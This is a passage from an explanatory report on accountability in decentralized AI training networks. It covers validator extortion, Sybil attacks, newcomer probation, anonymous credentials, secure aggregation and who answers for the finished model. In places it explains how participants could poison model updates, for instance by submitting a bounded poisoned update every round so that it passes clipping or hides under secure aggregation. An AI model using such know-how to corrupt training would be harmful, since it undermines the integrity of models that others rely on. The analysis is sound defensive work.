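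Making it easier to leave a network makes cheating harder to deter. In Qazi's example of reputation as a deterrent, participants in good standing made about 12 more per period than they could elsewhere. This extra income gives them a reason not to cheat, but it is also the most an extortioner could take per period before they would rather leave. Letting participants carry a good record to another network would reduce what an extortioner could take, but it would also make losing their place a weaker punishment for cheating.

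An appeal protects only participants who can afford to wait for their money. The fee should be low enough for small participants to pay, and the network should refund it if they win. The judges must also be independent of the validator, or participants may have to pay them off too.

Victims who report coercion need protection because they may fear revenge, as CoordX World's agents had reason to. One option is an information escrow, which the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed in 2012. A victim files a sealed report, which is released only if someone else accuses the same person, so no victim has to come forward alone. In an anonymous network, though, one person could file both reports, so the escrow would have to require deposits or proof that the accusers are different people.

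A penalty for provable discrimination can deter threats even if no one proves that a threat was made. Suppose a validator that gives unjustified low scores has an 80% chance of losing 500. Carrying out a threat to give such scores then costs it 400 on average, so a victim who knows this has good reason to refuse its demands. The validator might still accept the loss once to frighten future victims, which is a reason to remove repeat offenders.

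### When the penalty becomes the threat

Any power to punish cheats can also be used to threaten honest participants. In the earlier example of a Covenant-sized round with a $22 reward, deterring cheats required a $330 deposit. A validator that can only withhold pay can extort at most $22 from a participant that has finished the round. If it can also take the deposit on its own authority, it can extort up to $352, which is 16 times as much.

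A penalty for coercion could also be used to coerce. If a network slashed validators whenever a participant complained, participants could demand good scores by threatening to complain. Paying accusers a share of the slashed money would make this worse.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), a paper on collusion, suggests larger penalties for repeated or better-proven violations. This would also limit extortion. If a first finding costs 10% of the deposit, a corrupt validator can threaten a participant that has a clean record with a loss of $55 instead of $352. A participant with an earlier finding has more to lose from the next one and is therefore a better target, so old findings should expire.

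Dividing the power also helps. One validator could report an offence, a randomly drawn panel could repeat the work, and the network could hold the money until the time for an appeal had passed. The validator could then threaten Ana only with an accusation it expects to fail, and a rule like BTARD's would remove the validator from the network if it did fail.

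## Identity, newcomers and privacy: what accountability costs in openness

Removing a cheating node or a corrupt validator achieves little if its owner can register again the next day under another name. A network can prevent this by finding out more about its participants or by making a new name expensive, but either measure makes it less open.

Openness covers four separate things:

- who may join
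- what it costs to join
- whether participants use real names, lasting pseudonyms or names they can drop at will
- how much others learn about a participant's machine, data, work and income

A network's openness depends on both who may join and what hardware they need. Covenant-72B admitted anyone, but participants needed a machine that cost about $50 an hour to rent. INTELLECT-2 let people join with consumer graphics cards, but a central program had to invite each worker. Together, these workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the central training cluster.

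### Why one owner can pose as many

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argued that no large open network can rule out Sybil attacks unless some authority vouches for identities. In Douceur's model, participants know one another only through messages. Conditions are otherwise favourable, since every message arrives and nobody can forge a signature. To find out whether two names belong to two owners, a participant can set them a task that one owner could not manage alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. Or it can rely on others who have done so. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

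- A large owner can always have several names. If the smallest machine a network accepts has eight processors, an owner with 80 can pass as ten participants.
- The tests must take place at the same time. Otherwise one machine can pass test after test under a new name each time.
- Vouching can let in any number of fakes. If three members' word is enough for admission, an owner who controls three members can admit thousands of invented ones.
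- Members who vouch for newcomers must also coordinate the timing of their tests. Suppose 100 honest members test newcomers whenever they like, and admission requires ten vouchers. One small machine can visit ten groups of ten members in turn and obtain ten names. A network that could withstand a third of its identities being false would then withstand only a thirtieth of its owners being dishonest.

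Douceur thought it unrealistic to expect the machines in a large network to have nearly equal resources and to be tested all at once. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which covers 90 papers, found no general solution, although most proposals involved testing resources. Some networks depend on an authority without their designers realising it. For example, a limit per internet address relies on the organisations that assign addresses, and Douceur warned that if they changed how they assign them for unrelated reasons, they could undermine the limit.

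A training network meets the timing condition fairly naturally. Everyone in a Covenant-72B round trains during the same 20 minutes, so a machine working at full capacity under one name cannot do the same work under another. The training itself serves as the test, so nobody has to waste computing on puzzles. But this protects against Sybil attacks only as well as the network can recognise copied and invented pseudo-gradients.

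Even perfect checks would only limit an owner to as many identities as its computing can support. At $50 an hour per place, the machines to fill 11 of the 20 places in a Covenant-72B round would have cost about $13,200 a day, which a determined competitor could afford.

### Cheap names make newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines what happens when people can change their names for free. It describes a woman who invented an eating disorder to gain sympathy in an online support group. After the group found out and expelled her, she turned up in other groups with new stories.

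In their model, players meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, they get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see what was done under each name in the past. In every round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

Cooperation is stable when names are permanent because players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if players can change names at will, a cheat can collect its 2 points and return under a new name to partners who trust it again.

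The remedy is to make newcomers "pay dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes defect against them. Each defection gives the newcomer 2 points less than mutual cooperation would, and the established player 1 point more. If a tenth of the players leave every round, established players need to defect in about 58% of these meetings to make a cheat who returns under a new name lose as much as it gained by cheating. However, honest newcomers face the same defections, and the total payoff of all players falls by about 5%.

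Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do much better if there are many players and they occasionally make mistakes. For example, players could cooperate with newcomers but all defect forever once anyone cheats. This would deter cheating, but a single mistyped command would end cooperation for good. A training network could hardly adopt such a rule, because its machines fail every day. If it lets participants easily take new names, it has to treat newcomers worse than established participants.

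A network could instead charge an entry fee, which, unlike a deposit, does not require anyone to judge who deserves to lose it. But a fee can shut out the poor without deterring the rich. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and a given sum matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones. A player gains 1 point by cheating once and returning under a new name. A fee large enough to cancel this gain for a rich player would cost a poor one the equivalent of 100 points, while honest play earns only about 10 in total, so the poor player would stay away. Any fee low enough for the poor player to accept would be too low to deter the rich one.

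### Five kinds of entry rule

| Entry rule | What a second identity requires | Whom it shuts out | Whom it may fail to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitelist | Deceiving the organiser | Strangers, and anyone the organiser dislikes | Approved participants who turn dishonest |
| Deposit | More money, which an undetected cheat gets back | People without savings | A rich saboteur |
| Hardware minimum | Another machine | Owners of ordinary computers | Anyone who can rent enough machines |
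| Probation | More checked work | People who can't afford unpaid work or whose connections often fail | A patient attacker with a lot of computing |
| Proof of personhood | Another person's cooperation | People who can't or won't prove they are unique | Someone who buys other people's identities |

A whitelist is the simplest of these rules and can be temporary. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* said the company would screen computing providers on its test network and move to open entry over time.

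Gorbunov and colleagues worked out a probation for BTARD, their system of random checks and mutual accusations:

1. A newcomer computes gradients like everyone else and publishes a signed hash of each one. The others leave its gradients out of the model, and it may not act as a validator.
2. Randomly chosen validators repeat some of its calculations.
3. Once they have approved T of them without a break in the series, the newcomer becomes trusted.
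4. The others ban it for a single missing or false hash, even after it has become trusted.
5. There can be at most one newcomer on probation for every two trusted participants. The rest have to queue.

Suppose an attacker with one machine tries to get two identities through probation. At each step, it does the real work for identity A with probability p and for identity B otherwise, and invents the other result. The expected number of identities that pass is

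p^T + (1 − p)^T

If T is 10 and the attacker divides its time equally, this is about 0.002, compared with 1 if the attacker puts all its work into one identity. An attacker therefore doesn't benefit from splitting a machine among identities, and its influence stays roughly in proportion to its computing power.

The probation should last long enough for the model to recover from an attack before the attackers can return. In BTARD's tests, a probation lasting 10% of the training time was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery, even with 7 attackers among 16 participants. With 3 attackers, 1% was enough. At its average pace, training Covenant-72B would have taken about 80 days, so a newcomer would have worked for eight days on a 10% probation. At $50 an hour, the computing would have cost about $9,600, compared with the $330 deposit in the earlier example. The newcomer would never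 get that $9,600 back. A 1% probation would have cost about $960.

BTARD also discards newcomers' gradients, so nobody benefits from their dues. In Friedman and Resnick's model, dues do less harm if they benefit established players. A training network could instead use newcomers' work and hold back their first payments as a deposit. At $22 a round, a participant would build up $330 in 15 rounds, or just over five hours, so people without savings could join. The network would still have to limit newcomers' influence during this time, since a saboteur may not care about losing the deposit.

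Gorbunov and colleagues describe the probation as a heuristic, and their proofs about training don't cover it. An attacker can complete it honestly, attack, lose its place and start again, as often as its resources allow. The defence also requires attackers to have somewhat less than half of the computing power, because dishonest validators can skip their checks and use the saved time to support extra identities. The rule about missing hashes can force people with unreliable connections to repeat the probation after every failure.

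Proof of personhood limits identities per person instead of per machine. Ford and Strauss blame most failures of online accountability on disposable identities rather than anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each gets one online persona that need not reveal their name. Holding all the parties at the same time would meet Douceur's timing condition, since nobody could attend more than one.

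Under proof of personhood, a firm with 1,000 machines and a student with one would each get one persona in a training network, and the firm could pay students for theirs. It would probably be more useful for voting on the rules or choosing people to hear appeals than for admitting machines.

### Credentials that hide a name but keep a ban

Friedman and Resnick also show how people can stay anonymous without being able to escape a ban. An intermediary certifies only one pseudonym per person for each network. It knows who each person is but must not learn their pseudonym, so people disguise their pseudonyms before the intermediary signs them. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter.

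In this example with small numbers, every result is the remainder after dividing by 33. The intermediary signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which gives back the original number.

1. Ana's pseudonym is 4. She picks a secret number, 2, cubes it to get 8, and sends the intermediary 4 × 8 = 32.
2. The intermediary confirms that Ana has never had a certificate for this network and signs 32. The remainder of 32⁷ is again 32.
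3. Ana divides this by her secret number and gets 16.
4. Anyone can check that 16³ is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. The number 16 is therefore a valid signature on Ana's pseudonym, which the intermediary has never seen.

Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so nobody can work out the intermediary's signing power. If the network bans pseudonym 4, Ana cannot get a second certificate.

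The intermediary might still identify her from the timing if a new pseudonym appears just after her request. Friedman and Resnick advise waiting for a random period. The Pluralis-8B run had about 17 arrivals a day, so a random wait of up to three days would hide her among roughly 50 others.

A single pseudonym also links everything Ana does in the network. More advanced anonymous credentials avoid this. Ana holds a signed number that she keeps secret. In each round, she publishes a tag, which is a hash of her secret and the round number, along with a zero-knowledge proof that she made the tag from a properly signed secret. Her tags from different rounds look unrelated, but if she submits twice in one round, the tags are identical and the network rejects the second submission. To allow three submissions a round, the network can have participants include 1, 2 or 3 in the hash.

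The network can also exclude Ana without identifying her. It adds the tag from her bad submission to a list, and from then on every participant has to prove that its own secret did not produce any tag on the list. With a simple design, the work grows with the length of the list.

Credentials of this kind do not show whether the work was honest. Ana can sell or lend her secret, and a thief can use it. The intermediary can create any number of false participants, so it remains a central authority of the kind that Douceur thought unavoidable. Unlinkable tags are of little use if Ana uploads from the same internet address and is paid into the same wallet every round. Because nobody can connect her rounds, the network cannot easily build the kind of reputation for her that systems such as Gauntlet rely on.

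### When privacy hides the evidence

Participants may want to keep their updates secret as well as their names, because an update can reveal information about the data it was trained on. This was hardly a concern in Covenant-72B, which assigned participants public text, but it would matter a great deal if hospitals trained a model on patients' records. According to Nous Research, Psyche allows for private data by letting participants run their own data servers.

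Secure aggregation lets a network add up updates without seeing any individual one. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 20, Ana and Cara on 7, and Ben and Cara on 11. To keep the numbers small, they keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 100.

| | True update | Masks | Number sent |
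|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | +20 + 7 | 30 |
| Ben | 5 | −20 + 11 | 96 |
| Cara | 4 | −7 − 11 | 86 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 212, which leaves 12 |

The masks cancel out and leave the correct total. If Cara's update were a poisoned 60, she would send 42 and the total would be 68. The others might notice the strange total, but 42 looks no more suspicious than 86. If a participant disconnects halfway through, its masks do not cancel out. Practical systems therefore have participants share pieces of their secrets in advance, which the others can use to remove the leftover masks.

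Secure aggregation hides individual updates, which disables most defences that examine them. Gauntlet could not test one participant's effect on the loss, and CenteredClip could not shorten an individual update. BTARD does not work with private data.

A compromise is to reveal only the total of each small group's updates. If 20 participants are split into four random groups of five that change every round, a poisoner's group always contains a bad update, while an honest participant is in that group only about 21% of the time. After enough rounds, the poisoner should stand out, as bad machines did in the CLASP simulation. But smaller groups give less privacy. If the other four members of Ana's group conspire, they can subtract their own updates from the total to get hers.

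Participants can also prove that a hidden update stays within a size limit:

1. Ana commits to every value in her update, using a type of commitment that others can add together without opening.
2. She provides a zero-knowledge proof that the squares of her values add up to no more than the limit.
3. The network rejects updates without a valid proof.
4. It adds up the remaining commitments, and the participants jointly reveal only the total.

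For a large model, this takes a lot of bandwidth. A 32-byte commitment for each of Covenant-72B's parameters would come to 2.3 terabytes per participant per round. At the upload speed Lidin and colleagues assumed, 110 megabits per second, sending that would take almost two days. Committing only to the 1.1 billion values that remain after compression would require 36 gigabytes and take about 44 minutes, more than twice as long as the round's training. It would also show which values the participant had chosen to send, which might reveal something about its data.

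Random projections can make the proofs smaller. Ana multiplies the values of her update by random numbers and adds up the results. The average square of many such sums estimates the squared length of the update, with a typical error of about 10% for 200 sums. She then proves a limit on 200 numbers instead of billions, although she must still prove that she calculated them from the update she committed to.

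But even a proof that added no overhead would have the same weakness as clipping. In the example, a limit of 10 would stop Cara from submitting 60, but she could still submit a poisoned 10 every round. A network that trains on public text has little reason to hide its updates. One that trains on private records should probably admit only participants it knows, because hiding updates removes much of the evidence it would need against strangers.

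### What public records reveal about participants

Lidin and colleagues counted the participants in Covenant-72B by looking through the blockchain. Anyone can examine a single wallet in the same way to see what it earned and when it was active, and may be able to guess its owner's time zone or when the owner bought another machine. If the owner ever uses the wallet for a purchase under their real name, the seller can connect that name to the wallet's whole history, which the owner cannot delete. An extortioner could also use the blockchain to find the participants with the most to lose.

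Internet addresses are even more sensitive, because a rival who knows a machine's address can flood it with traffic just before a deadline. In INTELLECT-2, only the orchestrator could see workers' addresses. Jaghouar and colleagues considered letting workers pass the model to one another but decided against it, partly because this would have exposed their addresses. They used trusted relay servers instead, which gave workers more privacy from one another but made them rely more on a central party. Covenant-72B's participants also exchanged files indirectly, through storage run by Cloudflare.

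Hiding all scores and payments would protect participants but also conceal unfair treatment. As a compromise, a network could publish scores under changing pseudonyms, so that outsiders could check the overall distribution while auditors examined individual complaints.

### Who answers for the finished model?

Suppose every participant in a run works honestly, and the finished model is good at helping criminals break into hospital computers. The ledger shows no misconduct, and nobody loses a deposit. The network has held its participants accountable to one another for their work, but this is not the same as accountability to the public for the model. Public accountability requires someone who can explain what went into the model, test it before release, stop the training if necessary and pay for the harm it causes.

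Supporters of open training mainly worry about how few people control AI. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* argues that only large corporations can afford to develop advanced models, which limits who can contribute and leaves a closed organisation to decide what values the models should have. Open networks could give many more people a say in these decisions, and would make it harder for one government or company to cut off everyone else's access. They can also be more transparent than a company. Participants in Covenant-72B, for example, could download the updates that went into the model.

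In its October 2026 report, based partly on 36 interviews, the Decentralization Research Center adds that alternatives to concentrated AI can be worthwhile without matching the most advanced models. It also finds that most of these alternatives fall outside the safety debate, which is about a few frontier systems. On this view, rules written for the largest companies could needlessly burden small, useful projects.

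The case for stricter oversight is that regulators rely on computing being concentrated, and open networks aim to disperse it. A government can find a large datacentre from its electricity use and processor purchases, and order the owner to stop. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also relies on measuring computing, and places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If anonymous participants train such a model on scattered machines, there may be no site large enough to notice and no provider to hold responsible.

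Nous Research describes Psyche as resistant to censorship, and Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says that programs on the Solana blockchain coordinate its training runs. If a government could not censor such a network, it could not stop a dangerous run either. Once the network had published the model, nobody could recall the copies. Supporters and critics therefore disagree about whether this resistance is a benefit or a danger, and the answer depends largely on how capable the models become.

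So far, the models have used far less training compute than the level that worries most regulators. By the usual rule of thumb, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, around a twentieth of the European threshold. At the 20-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured, a successor would reach the threshold in about a year, but no larger open run appears to have finished since March 2026.

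Today's networks are also less anonymous than the debate suggests. Named companies organised INTELLECT-2, Psyche and Covenant-72B. A regulator could approach those companies, Cloudflare, or the firms that rent out machines with eight B200 processors and presumably know who pays for them. A run on thousands of home computers would be much harder to supervise. Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor shows that a network can continue after an organiser leaves, so responsibility for a model should not depend on who manages the network later.

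*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) proposes a way to trace responsibility when AI agents act on their own. A human signs a time-limited permission for an agent, so others can link the agent's actions to that human. This could help if owners let agents run their machines in a training network. But the framework lets humans use identifiers they created themselves, in which case the permission leads only to another pseudonym.

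The issuer of an anonymous credential could also keep the participant's real name sealed unless, for example, three out of five independent judges agree to open it. Participants would stay anonymous to the network, but a court could identify them. This would make sense for someone who deliberately poisoned a model. It would do little about harm from a model that everyone trained honestly, because that harm comes from the decisions about what to train and whether to release it. For large runs, requiring a named organiser who is responsible for those decisions would be more useful, and honest participants could keep their pseudonyms. A network without any organiser could not meet this requirement, so regulators would have to rely on the companies that supply its hardware and storage.

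### Four networks compared

"Permissionless" covers quite different arrangements, including INTELLECT-2's invitations and Covenant-72B's open entry for anyone with expensive hardware. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn RL Swarm* (2026) describes another network, from the company Gensyn, that anyone could join without a waiting list in May 2026. It runs on Gensyn's own blockchain, built on top of Ethereum. In the comparison, a dash marks a point left open.

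| | INTELLECT-2 | Psyche | Covenant-72B | Gensyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Registration, a hardware check and an invitation | Screening on the test network, with open entry planned | Anyone with at least eight B200 processors | Anyone, without a waiting list |
| Identity | Cryptographic address | Provider screened by the organiser | Bittensor registration, which can change hands | – |
| Checking | TOPLOC and related checks by trusted validators | – | Gauntlet's tests of loss and copying | A separate verification layer |
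| Penalty | Loss of stake and removal after a rejected file | – | Lower scores and pay, and exclusion from the average | – |
| Remaining central control | Orchestrator, validators, relay servers and training cluster | The organiser's screening | The validator's choice of uploads, and one company's storage | – |
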